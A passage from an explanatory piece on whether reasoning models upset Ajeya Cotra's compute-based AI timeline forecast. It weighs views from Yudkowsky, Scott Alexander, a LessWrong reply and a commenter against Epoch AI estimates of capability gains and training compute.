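Yudkowsky had expected new methods to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. The best candidates so far are reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

Alexander acknowledges a break in the trend but considers it too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for a broader argument, that AI would arrive before the 2050s because either existing methods would work quickly or researchers would find better ones. The LessWrong reply says that reasoning models are exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. It estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before.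 Much of the progress must then have come from a new use of computing that Cotra's model did not include.

A commenter defended Cotra by arguing that having a model reason at length soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers cannot keep extending reasoning as they did training runs. In the commenter's view, reasoning gave a one-time boost worth about two years of progress, and further gains still depend mainly on larger training runs.

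Epoch AI's estimates support Alexander on the size of the shift. Ho and his colleague Arden Berg found that the gains from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests were equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. That is as large as the gain from the transformer, but it is one of the eleven orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. It also fits into her framework as a burst of algorithmic progress. Her assumption that such progress is steady fits the data less well, since the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index more than doubled once developers changed their methods.
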